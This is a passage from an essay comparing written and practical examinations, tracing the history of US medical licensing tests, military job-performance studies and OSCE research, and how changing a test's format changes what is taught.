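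Contemporaries disagreed about what Oxford was giving up. One defender of the old method wrote in the 1850s that "viva voce examination catches out the crammer", and that it measured competence while written papers only classified people. A visitor who spent a morning watching Oxford orals was convinced of the "intense injustice" of using them to rank men who had worked for years. Both could be right, because the visitor was objecting to the use of orals for ranking, where a slightly harder question or a sterner examiner can lower a student by several places. The defender was concerned with whether a student understood the subject at all, which an examiner may be able to settle with a few well-chosen follow-up questions, even if they can't separate the tenth-best student from the eleventh.

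But the viva did not always catch students who had crammed. Stray found that undergraduates passed down manuscript collections of standard arguments and used them in disputations, so a disputation on a familiar thesis was nearly as predictable as a written paper. To catch cramming, the examiner needs the freedom to follow up the answers, as in Turing's example, and enough time to do it. Oxford's examiners in the 1820s were free to follow up but did not have enough time.

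### American doctors and real patients

American medical licensing is the most complete example, because its examiners dropped a practical test, later introduced another and then dropped that too. The table shows the main changes in the national examination.

| Years | Written part | Practical part |
|---|---|---|
| 1916–1921 | Essays | Real patients, laboratory work, surgery on animal tissue |
| 1922–1953 | Essays | Bedside examination of real patients |
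| 1954–1961 | Multiple choice | Bedside examination of real patients |
| 1961–2004 | Mainly multiple choice | None for US graduates; actors as patients for foreign graduates from 1998 |
| 2004–2020 | Mainly multiple choice, on computer | Actors as patients, for all candidates |
| Since 2020 | Mainly multiple choice, on computer | None |

Before there was a national examination, each state gave its own, which was typically oral and had no fixed standard. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1889, the lawyer Marmaduke Dent complained that West Virginia's board had no objective criteria for passing candidates and could hardly apply its standards consistently when each candidate had a different examination. The court upheld the state's licensing law, but people continued to raise Dent's complaint over the next 130 years.

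By the early twentieth century most boards relied on written papers, but a few wanted something closer to practice. Johnson (2018), in *‘Practical Examinations’*, describes how Minnesota introduced a practical test in 1908–09, when only Massachusetts and Ohio had one. The candidate spent about an hour and a half with a hospital patient, wrote up the case, and then answered questions on it and on similar conditions. Hannah Hurd, a board member, wrote in 1917 that two patients would be fairer than one, because a candidate who happened to know the disease had an advantage and one who didn't had no second chance, but her board could not afford a second patient. Seventeen states included practical tests in their examinations in 1920, but boards then quietly cut them back because they were so hard to organise.

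The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) was founded in 1915 to give a single examination good enough for every state to accept. It held the first in Washington in October 1916, over six days, for ten candidates. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) quotes a contemporary description of the medical part. Each candidate saw three hospital patients, with diseases that included typhoid, tuberculosis and aortic aneurysm. He had an hour and twenty minutes with the first, wrote up the history and physical findings, requested the laboratory tests he thought necessary, and then defended his diagnosis aloud. He had twenty minutes with each of the other two, for a test of physical examination alone.

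Candidates also took a surgical test. According to WHYY's *100 years later, medical licensing exam still a herculean task*, they had to sew two pieces of fresh dog intestine together end to end. The examiners clamped one end and filled the gut with water to a set pressure, and a candidate passed if the join didn't leak. The test needed almost no judgement from the examiner, although boards later often gave subjective marking as the reason for abandoning practical tests.

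All of this was expensive, but charitable foundations paid most of the cost at first, so candidates paid only $5. When the foundations' money ran out, the fee rose to $80, or about $1,200 in modern money according to *Step 2 CS, Part One*, The Sheriff of Sodium's critical history of the examination. Only 701 doctors earned the Board's diploma in the first ten years.

### Multiple choice and the case for it

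When John Hubbard took charge of the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in 1950, its examiners were already struggling with the number of essays, inconsistent marks and late results. Over the next three years, the Board and the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, compared essays with multiple-choice questions. In 1954 the Board dropped essays from the first two parts of its examination. The decision was commercially risky. Wainer, who worked for the Board, reports that 16 states, including Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania, withdrew and went back to their own, mainly oral, tests. All but Texas returned within six years.

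Wainer defends the change by explaining how an indirect test can be better than a direct one. A score can fluctuate by chance, because of a lenient marker or an unlucky topic, and it can be biased because the questions measure something slightly different from the ability in question. Essays are direct tests, but their scores fluctuate a great deal. As early as 1909, the College Board, which ran college entrance examinations, found that the marks many graders gave a single essay varied about as much as marks across many candidates. Multiple-choice questions may be biased, but a candidate can answer dozens in the time one essay takes, so a bad choice of topic matters less, and a machine marks every candidate's answers the same way.

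Wainer describes a study in which examinees wrote two half-hour essays and spent another half-hour on 40 multiple-choice questions testing verbal ability. The multiple-choice score correlated more closely with each essay score than the essay scores did with each other, so it predicted performance on one essay better than the other essay did.

This sounds paradoxical, but it follows from how chance errors weaken a correlation. Call the correlation between two versions of the same test its reliability. If a written test has reliability a, a direct test has reliability b, and the abilities behind them correlate at ρ, then the correlation between their scores is about

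r = ρ √(a b).

Suppose, with invented figures, that two essays correlate at .50, the multiple-choice test has a reliability of .90, and the abilities underlying the two kinds of test correlate at ρ = .90. The multiple-choice test will then correlate with an essay at .90 × √(.90 × .50), or about .60, so it predicts an essay score better than another essay does. With these reliabilities, this holds whenever ρ is above about .75.

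The argument depends on ρ, however, and ρ is likely to be higher between verbal questions and essays than between verbal questions and sewing up an intestine. Repeated testing also tends to cancel out chance errors but not bias, so a doctor who reads well and examines patients badly will score too high on every written paper. Adding more cases, as Hurd wanted, is another way to reduce chance error. If a single bedside case has a reliability of .50, the average of eight comparable cases has a reliability of about .89. The OSCE works on this principle, though it costs a lot more than printing another 40 questions.

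### The end of the bedside examination

Multiple choice replaced essays in the Board's examination in 1954, but candidates continued to examine real patients in the third part for several more years. The connection between the two changes is therefore looser than The Sheriff of Sodium suggests when it blames multiple choice for the end of the clinical examination.

Accounts differ about when the Board dropped the bedside oral. The Board gives 1961 in *An Evaluation of Clinical Skills in the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2002), whereas Tsichlis and colleagues and OBG Management (2003) give 1964. The Board ran the examination, so 1961 is the better date. Some candidates may have gone through the old procedure for a few years afterwards, which would explain the later date.

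Cost and logistics counted against the bedside test, as they had in Minnesota, but the Board's own studies of it in the late 1950s were more damaging. Tsichlis and colleagues report that candidates' results depended more on who examined them than on the candidates themselves. They give no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. If they are even roughly right, keeping the test would have meant denying some good doctors a licence because their examiner was harsh, and licensing some bad ones because theirs was kind.

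British medical schools had the same doubts. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* describes growing criticism of oral and bedside examinations as unreliable, and a 1974 proposal that examiners use checklists. The British standardised the practical test, but the NBME went without one, so for about forty years American graduates could get a licence without any national examiner watching them with a patient.

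*Beyond Measure* says that bedside skills declined in internal medicine, and blames the loss of the specialty's own high-stakes bedside examination, which was also dropped because it seemed too subjective. This is the opinion of experienced teachers, and may be correct. But when a board cancels a practical test, it also stops collecting the scores that would reveal a decline. Hospitals, machines and medical schools all changed over the same decades too, so any decline could have other causes. The historical record is good evidence of why the examiners acted and in what order, but not of how much skill was lost, if any.

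### A practical test returns

The pressure to bring back a practical test arose largely over doctors who had trained abroad. By the end of the 1970s they made up about a fifth of American physicians, and the directors of hospital training programmes complained that some who had passed the written exams could barely interview a patient. The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates, which certifies these doctors, developed a test in which actors played patients and made it compulsory in 1998. Foreign graduates then asked why American graduates didn't have to take it.

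The NBME had been considering such a test since at least 1973, when a committee recommended one. Large trials with actors followed in the mid-1970s. In 1985 a task force under George Miller, who later proposed the pyramid of competence, urged the Board to lead the work. By 2002 the Board could argue that written and clinical scores correlated only moderately, and that some candidates passed every written paper but repeatedly failed the practical test.

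The Board's new examination, Step 2 Clinical Skills, opened in 2004 as part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The Board had planned for each candidate to see 10 to 12 actors playing patients, spending 15 minutes interviewing and examining each one and then 10 minutes writing notes. This dealt with most of the old complaints, because all candidates saw comparable cases, and enough of them to reduce the effect of luck. But the test was also narrower. An actor could describe the symptoms of an aortic aneurysm, but the candidate couldn't detect one by examining the actor. The examination had no child patients, for practical and ethical reasons, and it didn't test suturing.

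In 2002 the Board estimated that each examination would cost about $950, not counting travel. It expected around 23,000 first-time candidates a year, for a total of over $20 million annually. The fee was $975 at first, and by 2020 it was $1,300 for American graduates and $1,600 for foreign graduates. Most candidates also had to travel, because the Board had dropped a plan to hold the test at medical schools and used a few regional centres instead.

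The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that money was behind the NBME's new clinical examination. Once the Commission's clinical test became compulsory, far fewer foreign graduates applied, and the number taking the first USMLE paper fell from 33,597 in 1995 to 9,844 in 1999. The NBME depended on those fees, and an expensive new examination would help to replace them. The Sheriff of Sodium also found little explanation for the move to regional centres, but the Board explained in its 2002 report that testing at medical schools would have cost $1,600 to $2,000 a candidate and been harder to keep secure and uniform. The Board's committees had asked for a clinical test 25 years before its income fell, so money probably explains the timing of the examination better than the idea for it.

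### Why it ended again

Many students hated the examination from the start. It was pass or fail, so a good performance did nothing for their applications, and nearly all American graduates passed. Tsichlis and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost over $1.1 million to find one American student who failed more than once. In 2016 over 16,000 people signed a petition to abolish it. The estimate is a strong argument about value for money, but it counts only students who failed repeatedly and leaves out any who learned to examine patients properly because they knew the test was coming.

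The evidence that the test measured clinical skill was also thin. Two NBME studies compared its results with ratings of the same doctors in hospital training. They found modest correlations for interpreting data and for communication, but none for gathering data from patients, a large part of what the test was meant to measure. When the Commission began to require an English test for health workers in 2020, its president noted that the pass rates were similar to those of the old clinical test. Two tests with similar pass rates can fail different people, so this is not enough to support Tsichlis and colleagues' inference that Step 2 Clinical Skills had mainly been testing spoken English.

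The USMLE's sponsors suspended the examination in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They planned to return within 12 to 18 months with a better version that candidates could take online, but abandoned it on 26 January 2021. In a USMLE podcast (2021), David Johnson, who had written about Minnesota's experiment three years earlier, said that no single factor was decisive. He and a colleague mentioned the fee, the travel, unreliable internet connections and the difficulty of ensuring equal access. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, reported reactions from "utter dismay to sheer delight", with most of the delight among students. The separate licensing examination for osteopathic doctors lost its practical part soon afterwards.

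No national practical test has taken its place. USMLE (2021) pointed to the computer-based case simulations in the last step of the examination and to extra communication questions in the first, but conceded that these were no replacement. They belong at "knows how" on Miller's pyramid, because the candidate decides what to do for a patient on a screen. Foreign graduates can meet the Commission's clinical requirement through several other pathways, together with the English test. Medical schools are again responsible for judging the bedside skill of American graduates, and most already run their own examinations with actors. Schools in Florida have formed *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* to assess their students jointly, because passes from different schools are otherwise hard to compare.

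## Studies that gave the same people a written and a practical test

In 1980 the US military had a pressing reason to give the same people two full examinations and compare the results, and unlike most licensing boards, it could afford to.

### A scoring error and what followed

People who want to enlist in the US armed forces take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, ten written tests on subjects from arithmetic and vocabulary to car repair. In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that since 1976 it had been converting scores with a faulty formula, which inflated the results of weaker applicants. According to the National Research Council, the services had enlisted about 250,000 people who would normally have fallen below the minimum standard. Congress wanted to know how these people were doing in their jobs. Nobody knew, because the services had mostly compared battery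 scores with training grades, which themselves came largely from written tests.

The military's Job Performance Measurement Project tested more than 15,000 first-term troops in about 30 jobs. After removing duplicate and outdated tasks, researchers still had 300 to 400 for each job, and they cut these to about 15 for the practical test. They divided each task into steps, and an examiner watched each person carry them out.

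The test for Marine riflemen resembled a medical OSCE. It had seven stations indoors and seven in the field, each lasting up to 30 minutes and out of sight and hearing of the others. Examiners changed stations from day to day to avoid boredom, and those who had been supervisors had to learn not to step in when someone made a mistake. The project belongs at "shows how" on Miller's pyramid because it measured how well troops could do a task when asked, not how well they did it on an ordinary day.

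Many of the troops also took a multiple-choice test on their job or received ratings of their work from supervisors and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know whether any of these cheaper measures could substitute for the practical test.

### Job knowledge and practical skill in sixteen jobs

The table gives the National Research Council's figures for how closely each measure correlated with practical scores. The Navy ratings came from supervisors, and there are no ratings for the Marine Corps.

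| Job | Written job knowledge | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-gunner (Marines) | .61 | |
| Administrative specialist (Army) | .57 | .22 |
| Radio teletype operator (Army) | .56 | .28 |
| Mortarman (Marines) | .55 | |
| Radioman (Navy) | .54 | .35 |
| Rifleman (Marines) | .52 | |
| Assaultman (Marines) | .49 | |
| Tank crewman (Army) | .47 | .27 |
| Medical specialist (Army) | .46 | .22 |
| Infantryman (Army) | .44 | .28 |
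| Motor transport operator (Army) | .43 | .24 |
| Machinist's mate, engine room (Navy) | .43 | .33 |
| Cannon crewman (Army) | .41 | .25 |
| Machinist's mate, generator room (Navy) | .39 | .19 |
| Military police (Army) | .37 | .28 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic (Army) | .35 | .18 |

Written scores correlated with practical scores in every job, from .35 for mechanics to .61 for machine-gunners. Administrative specialists, who work mostly with text, had one of the higher correlations. If written tests leave out manual work, one might expect the low correlation for mechanics and the high one for administrative specialists, but not the high one for machine-gunners. Some of the variation between jobs is probably chance.

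The written tests were also much better substitutes for practical tests than ratings were, even though the raters knew the troops and had seen them work. The only exception was among engine-room sailors, whose ratings of each other correlated .45 with practical scores, just above the .43 for written knowledge tests.

These correlations are lower than they would be if the tests were free of chance error. The formula that explained why a multiple-choice test can predict an essay score can be turned round to estimate the correlation between the abilities themselves. If the scores correlate at r, and the tests have reliabilities a and b, then

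ρ = r / √(a b).

For sailors in the engine room, the practical test had a reliability of about .72, and the National Research Council assumed .85 for the written one. This gives

ρ = .43 / √(.72 × .85) = .55.

If the tests for the other jobs had the same reliabilities, the correlations would rise from .35–.61 to about .45–.78. By this estimate, job knowledge and practical skill overlap considerably but are not the same. The corrected correlations describe the underlying abilities, but a commander who has to pick sailors by their written scores can only use the scores as they are, including their errors.

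The psychologist John Hunter estimated higher correlations, of up to .80, between job knowledge and practical tests. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, cites an analysis by Hunter and a co-author in which 11 such correlations averaged .78. Hunter argued that knowing how to do something and being able to do it are much the same, which is roughly the view that Ryle attacked.

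Hunter corrected for restriction of range as well as for unreliability. Troops who failed the entrance test or dropped out of training never reach the practical test, so those who remain are more alike than the people who applied, and this lowers the correlation. A standard correction estimates the correlation R in the wider group as

R = u r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where u is the spread of written scores in the wider group divided by their spread among those tested. To get from .55 to .80, u has to be about 2, so the wider group's scores must vary twice as much. The National Research Council objected that adjustments this large depend on strong assumptions.

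The correlation also depends on who is in the wider group. Applicants who haven't learned the job would do badly both at the job and on a written test about it. Including them raises the correlation because training people improves both scores. Training a language model mostly on text may not improve both. Hunter's .80 could be right for a group that ranges from novices to experts, even if the correlation is much lower among sailors who have all finished the same course.

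### Navigation, shooting and talking

A single correlation for a whole job hides large differences between its tasks. The Marine Corps compared riflemen's scores on each task with their general aptitude scores from the written entrance tests. The table shows some of the results, with the last column corrected for the reliability of the practical task.

| Task | Reliability of the task | Correlation with aptitude | Corrected correlation |
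|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | .73 | .51 | .60 |
| Tactical measures | .61 | .38 | .49 |
| Communications | .47 | .30 | .44 |
| First aid | .27 | .29 | .56 |
| Light antitank weapon | .48 | .26 | .38 |
| Live rifle fire | .45 | .13 | .19 |
| Hand grenades | .25 | .02 | .04 |

The correction brings the result for first aid much closer to that for navigation, but barely changes the results for rifle fire or grenades. Someone who does well on a written reasoning test is likely to find the way across country with a map, but only slightly more likely than others to hit a target. The written tests measured aptitude, however, and a written test about marksmanship might have predicted shooting better.

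Because of these differences, the agreement between written and practical scores depends partly on how much each task counts toward the practical score. Live rifle fire made up a quarter of a rifleman's total. If the Marine Corps had given more weight to navigation and less to shooting, the same aptitude test would have appeared to predict the same men's skill better.

General aptitude still had considerable practical value. Among 7,093 troops in 23 jobs, those with the highest aptitude scores did slightly better on practical tests in their first year than those with the lowest scores did after more than three years. A written test on a relevant subject could predict practical scores better than a general one. Among Army mechanics, the entrance test on cars and tools correlated .26 with practical scores, more than any of the tests of vocabulary, reading or mathematics.

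The Air Force tried an oral test in which an interviewer asked airmen how they would do a task, sometimes with the equipment in front of them, and scored their explanations. This let the researchers cover tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to perform. The interview scores correlated .81 with practical scores for air traffic controllers, .57 for avionic communications specialists and .54 for jet engine mechanics.

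A controller's job is largely deciding what to say to pilots and saying it, so an interview is close to a practical test. For a mechanic, explaining how to fit a part is a different task from fitting it. Even so, the .54 for interviews is well above the .35 for written knowledge among Army mechanics. The jobs and services were different, so these figures don't give a fair comparison of interviews and written tests. The interviews also took place alongside the practical tests, and an examiner's impression of an airman in one may have affected the score in the other.

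### The gap between black and nonminority troops

Black troops scored on average .78 of a standard deviation below nonminority troops on the written job knowledge tests and .36 below on the practical tests. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average black soldier would have outscored about 22 percent of nonminority troops on the written tests and 36 percent on the practical tests.

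The National Research Council suspected that the written format itself caused much of the difference. The gap on the general entrance test, which was also multiple-choice, was .85, almost the same as on the job knowledge tests. If reading speed or familiarity with multiple-choice tests affects the scores, the written tests partly measure something they weren't meant to, and this puts one group at a disadvantage.

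Chance error could also explain some of the difference, because it spreads scores out and so makes any gap between groups smaller in standard deviations. To explain all of it, the practical tests would need a reliability below about .2, far below the .72 estimated for the engine room. The practical tests may also have left out knowledge that matters on the job, for instance in emergencies, in which case they would understate the gap between groups. Some samples were also small, with fewer than 25 black troops in seven of the 21 jobs that had practical scores.

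Civilian studies have had mixed results. Smith describes a study in which 87 metal-trades apprentices took a written test and machined a workpiece to spoken instructions. Minority apprentices scored much lower on all five parts of the written test, but did not differ significantly from the others in how accurately they cut the metal or how well they finished it. With so few apprentices, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. Among telephone operators who handled calls for an hour, white operators scored higher than black operators on every practical measure and on nearly all the written tests. Practical tests don't always narrow the gap, but an employer who replaces a practical test with a written one risks turning away people who can do the work.

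### Written papers and clinical examinations

Medical schools have made many smaller comparisons, and most of their correlations are lower than the military's. At Sorbonne University in Paris, 837 fifth-year students took a one-hour written paper on paediatrics and an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* (Lemoine, Sabourdin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation (rho) of .29 for one class and .21 for the next, after adjusting for how hard each session was. Of the students in the top third on the written paper, 45.3 percent were also in the top third in the OSCE, compared with about 33 percent expected if the two results were unrelated.

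Lemoine and colleagues conclude that the two examinations test different skills. But their OSCE had only two stations of eight minutes each, so a student who met an unfamiliar problem at one had little chance to make up the lost marks.

Lebdai, Bouvard and colleagues (2023), in *Objective structured clinical examination versus traditional written examinations*, estimated a reliability of .6 for a longer OSCE, with nine stations, at a French medical school in Angers. If each Paris station were as reliable as each Angers station, two of them would give a reliability of only about .25. If the written paper had a reliability of .67, the two Paris examinations could not be expected to correlate above √(.25 × .67), or about .41, even if they measured exactly the same ability. Correcting for this raises the Paris correlations from .29 to about .71 and from .21 to about .51. These figures are rough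 because they rely on borrowed reliabilities, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between the Paris examinations came from the shortness of the OSCE.

The Angers results support the same conclusion. The 400 students there took a practice OSCE and then, six months later, a real one with different cases. Their scores in the real one correlated .4 with both the practice OSCE and a written paper on clinical cases, so the written paper predicted performance in a practical test about as well as another practical test did. Lebdai and colleagues argue that a correlation this low shows that an OSCE isn't redundant with written papers, but by the same reasoning the second OSCE wasn't redundant with the first. Some students' ranks may have changed because they learned more from the practice session than others, but the nine stations were clearly an imprecise measure of each student.

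Chang, Holbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests*, reviewed 21 such studies. Of 40 correlations between total scores, 31 were below .40. The reviewers list several possible reasons, including that OSCEs measure something different and that OSCEs aren't very good measures. They conclude that the low correlations can't show whether an OSCE is worth its cost, which can exceed $600 a student.

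The lowest correlation, .13, comes from the most manual task. Haupt and Kanzow compared 447 dental students' written and practical scores on root canals, and found that written scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in practical scores. When they paired a random student who passed the practical test with one who failed, the student who passed had the higher written score 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. Again, both tests were short, since root canals were only part of the written paper and each student treated one tooth. If each test had a reliability of .50, correcting for this would raise the correlation to only .26.

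### The London exception

At University College London, by contrast, written and practical examinations agreed almost perfectly. McManus, Woolf and colleagues (2013), in *The Academic Backbone*, combined written marks from all five years of medical school and did the same for practical marks, which came from laboratory-style practicals in the first two years and clinical examinations in the last three. For 726 students the two totals correlated .849. Their reliabilities were .909 and .796, so the corrected correlation is

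.849 / √(.909 × .796) = .998.

McManus and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The written and practical marks did not form separate groups, as they should have if the two kinds of examination called on different abilities. The second, weaker pattern in the data separated the first two years, when students learn basic science, from the three clinical years. A student's performance depended a little on the stage of the course and hardly at all on whether the examination was written or practical.

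The London study differs from the others mainly in how much testing it combined. McManus and colleagues put the reliability of a single year's written examination at about .67, and of a single practical examination at .44. Scores on one written and one practical examination would therefore be expected to correlate at only √(.67 × .44), or about .54, even if the underlying abilities were identical. Nearly all the correlations in Chang and colleagues' review could look low partly because of this unreliability.

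But .998 is probably too high. Working hard or being ill in the third year would have affected a student's marks in both of that year's examinations. The correction treats such effects as chance errors in each total, although they move both totals in the same direction and so help them to agree. There are also hints of a difference in later examinations for hospital doctors. The London written marks predicted the first written paper better than the practical marks did (.73 against .65), while the practical marks were slightly better at predicting a clinical examination (.44 against .40), though only 59 doctors had taken it.

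The students had also spent years on the same wards and in the same lectures, and a diligent student learns from both. An OSCE tests many things that people can learn partly from books, such as which questions to ask and what a finding means. The London result is good evidence that written papers can rank medical students in much the same order as clinical examinations do, but it's much weaker evidence that written tests can rank people by how well they fill teeth, suture wounds or fire rifles.

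### Why practical scores are unreliable

Disagreement between examiners helped to end the bedside examination in American medicine, but the military largely solved this problem in its practical tests. Two of the services found that scores hardly depended on the examiner, which the National Research Council credits to clear and objective scoring forms. Scores depended far more on which tasks a soldier happened to get. Someone who was good at one task was often not especially good at the next, and 15 tasks were too few for these differences to even out.

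The metal-trades apprentices showed the same pattern. Examiners agreed almost perfectly on how accurately the apprentices had cut the metal, with a correlation of .95, but scores on the different parts of the test were much less consistent, with a reliability of .50.

In studies published in the early 1990s, Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Jerome Pine had American schoolchildren carry out short science investigations with real equipment, such as finding out which paper towel holds the most water or what is inside a sealed electrical box. An observer scored how each child went about it. Different observers gave similar scores, but a child who did well in one investigation often did badly in another.

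The three researchers also compared several substitutes for watching a child work. The best was the notebook in which children recorded what they did and found. Computer simulations and written questions were poorer substitutes for observing an individual child. The notebook is also text, but children have to do the investigation to fill it in, whereas they can answer a written question about paper towels without using any. Mistakes made with the equipment are therefore likely to show up in the notebook.

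### Which test predicts the job

An institution can have good reasons to accept a substitute that is not equivalent to the practical test. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, suggests comparing measures on validity, reliability, how well they stand up to heavy use, cost, and whether the people concerned will accept them. Written tests tend to be reliable and inexpensive. Gottfredson also notes that reliability matters more for some purposes than others. An unreliable practical test can still show which entrance test works best, if enough people take it, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

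Validity is the hardest of these to judge, because a practical test is only a sample of the job. Smith describes a shirt factory that used three practical tests to choose sewing machine operators. Applicants clipped pieces of cloth together, threaded needles and sewed along a pattern on a slowed-down machine. Although the tests closely copied parts of the job, operators' times on them barely correlated with their piece-rate earnings (-.02, -.06 and -.08). Perhaps earnings were a bad measure of skill, or perhaps a few minutes of sewing don't show who can keep up the pace all day.

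Another study that Smith reviews followed Navy recruits who had failed the written test for machinist's school. Researchers taught them a few sample tasks, such as cutting a gasket, and tested them on these before they went to sea. After nine months, scores on the sample tasks predicted performance on practical tests somewhat better than the Navy's written tests did. After 18 months, the written tests predicted most of the practical results, and the sample tasks predicted none. The researchers suggested that specific skills help people at the start of a job, while general ability matters more as they go on learning. However, only 34 of the original 99 recruits remained at 18 months, and critics found several faults in the analysis.

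Chang and colleagues cite a Canadian study that followed candidates from the national medical licensing examination into practice, where other doctors reviewed the quality of their care. Low scores on the written part predicted poor care, and adding scores from the practical part, the OSCE, did not significantly improve the prediction. This is among the best evidence in favour of written tests, because it compares both tests with real work instead of with each other. But only doctors who had passed both parts could practise, so the study can't show what would have happened if candidates who failed the OSCE had also been allowed to practise.

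In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research and argued that earlier reviews had corrected too much for restriction of range, the adjustment that helped Hunter to reach .80. On their revised estimates, job knowledge tests correlated .40 with job performance and practical work samples .33, whereas an influential earlier review had put work samples at .54. Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so the higher figure for written tests may not mean that they predict practical skill better. In the military project, such ratings were only weakly related to how well troops did their tasks. A supervisor may notice whether a worker explains things well and asks sensible questions more easily than whether every bolt is tight.

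### Ranking people and judging them competent

The military project could show which soldiers were better than others, but not which were good enough to do their jobs. Its researchers wanted scores to vary widely, so they avoided tasks that nearly everyone would pass or fail. The National Research Council thought this was a mistake because Congress had asked whether troops could do their jobs.

Licensing examinations have to set a passing standard, so they give some evidence of how often people who pass a written test fail a practical one. In Canada, candidates had to pass a written paper before they could take a 14-station practical examination (OSCE). Between 1992 and 1999, about 11 percent of more than 10,000 candidates failed the OSCE at the first attempt, according to *An Evaluation of Clinical Skills in the United States Medical Licensing Examination*. More than 4 percent of those who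 had passed the written paper had still not passed the OSCE after several attempts. Among foreign graduates who took the American clinical test, most of whom had already passed two written papers, about 20 percent failed the first time and over 5 percent had not passed on later attempts.

Some of the first-time failures must have been bad luck, given how much scores vary from one set of cases to another. Repeated failures are harder to explain by luck, and they suggest that a small group of candidates had the knowledge the written papers required but couldn't use it with a patient to the examiners' standard. For some foreign graduates, the difficulty may have been spoken English, which a doctor in an American hospital also needs.

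The National Board of Medical Examiners expected only 3 to 5 percent of students at American schools to fail its new examination at first, and perhaps 1 to 1.5 percent never to pass. It pointed out that the examination would exclude about as many people each year as the written papers did. The Board was arguing for its own examination, and it gave no written scores for the candidates who had failed the clinical tests. If most of them had only just passed on paper, a higher written pass mark would have caught many of them for much less money. If their written scores were typical, no written pass mark could have caught many of them without also failing large numbers of competent doctors.

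## Cases in which a new form of test changed what was taught

When researchers give the same people a written and a practical test, they measure skills learned while preparing for the tests then in use. Changing the tests can change what people learn. Suppose a college finds that its apprentices' written and practical scores agree closely, so it drops the bench test to save money. Next year's apprentices know that nobody will watch them clean a spark plug, so they spend less time in the workshop and more on past papers. Their written scores hold steady or rise while their practical skill falls.

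Norman Frederiksen, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *The Real Test Bias* (1981) that the most worrying fault in tests was their effect on what schools teach. Because multiple-choice tests were cheaper, he wrote, they had virtually driven out tests in which students write their own answers, and schools under pressure to raise scores would neglect whatever the tests left out. He read the research as showing that format made little difference in tests of basic skills but did matter for complex problem-solving. He suggested that schools might justify the cost of better tests by also using them for practice and feedback. In 1987 James Popham, another American testing specialist, wanted to exploit the effect of tests on teaching. He argued that if teachers were going to teach to the test anyway, giving them a test worth teaching to was the cheapest way to improve teaching.

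The effect should be strong only when candidates know what the examiner will score, care about the result, and can learn the scored part without the rest. Candidates can prepare for multiple-choice questions about sutures without practising suturing, for example, whereas preparing for an exam by attempting unfamiliar proofs is itself practice in mathematics.

A good experiment would introduce a new test in some schools, keep the old one in similar schools, and measure students' skill separately in both. Nobody did this in the wartime Navy, in American medical licensing or in English schools, which supply the before-and-after cases below. In each case, everyone got the new test at about the same time, so anything else that changed then could explain the results. In the medical and English cases, the people who came after the change also differed from those who came before it.

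### The gunner's mates

During the Second World War, Frederiksen worked on the aptitude tests that the US Navy used to assign recruits to its training schools. In the journal article *The Real Test Bias*, Frederiksen (1984) described a school for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain and repair a ship's guns. Tests of reading and verbal ability best predicted grades there, which seemed odd for a job done with tools. They did so because the instructors taught by lecture and demonstration, then set written examinations based on the lectures and manuals.

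Frederiksen and his colleagues devised practical tests in which students had to remove, replace and adjust parts of real guns. The instructors complained that these were too hard, and the first students to take them did badly. Later classes heard what the tests involved and began to practise. Although nobody had ordered a change in the course, the instructors moved the chairs and the lectern out of the classroom and brought in more guns. Students were soon doing so well that the tests had become too easy.

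The relationship between aptitude tests and grades changed too. Reading and verbal ability now predicted grades less strongly, and mechanical aptitude and knowledge predicted them more strongly. This probably would have happened even if the lessons had stayed the same, because the grades now depended on handling guns. It is still a warning about selection, because if the Navy had trusted the old grades, it would have chosen good readers to repair its guns, and the statistics would have appeared to support the choice.

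The rise in practical scores is better evidence that the teaching changed. It came within a few classes at one school, and it's hard to think of anything else that would have improved sailors' handling of guns so quickly. But Frederiksen told the story about forty years later, in support of his own argument, and there was no second school for comparison. The students also knew which tasks would be on the test. Those tasks came from the job, so practising them was worthwhile, but the scores don't show whether the students got better at dealing with faults they had never seen.

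### Foreign medical graduates

The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates tried out a version of its clinical test in 1985, 13 years before making it compulsory for doctors who had trained abroad. Tsichlis and colleagues report that 32 percent of foreign graduates in the pilot failed, meaning they scored more than two standard deviations below the American average. If American scores followed a bell curve, only about 2 percent of Americans would have failed. According to The Sheriff of Sodium, the foreign graduates were weaker mainly at physical examination and at recognising abnormal laboratory results.

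Once the test was compulsory, few candidates seemed to have these weaknesses. Tsichlis and colleagues say that 97 percent passed in the first several years, and that 80 percent of the others failed because of their spoken English or their manner with patients. The Sheriff of Sodium attributes every failure between 1998 and 2000 to communication, and concludes that the test's existence had made candidates prepare.

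This may be weaker support for the mechanism than it looks, because the two sets of results are hard to compare. *The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates' Clinical Skills Assessment* (2002), the Commission's own account, reports a pass rate of about 80 percent for first-time candidates. The 97 percent may include people who passed on a later attempt, or the earliest candidates may have been unusually strong.

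The test had also changed. *ECFMG assessment of clinical competence of graduates of foreign medical schools* (Sutnick, Stillman and colleagues, 1993) describes a later trial version that used pictures on laser videodisc to test whether doctors could interpret diagnostic procedures. The Commission's description of the compulsory test mentions no such part. Candidates questioned and examined each of ten actors and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan for further investigation. A candidate who couldn't read a laboratory result would have been unlikely to fail because of it.

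Weakness at physical examination could also go unnoticed. Candidates had to pass two components separately, so a high score on one could not make up for failing the other. One covered communication, including spoken English. The other combined history-taking, physical examination and the written note, so a doctor who examined patients poorly could make up the marks with good questions and a good note.

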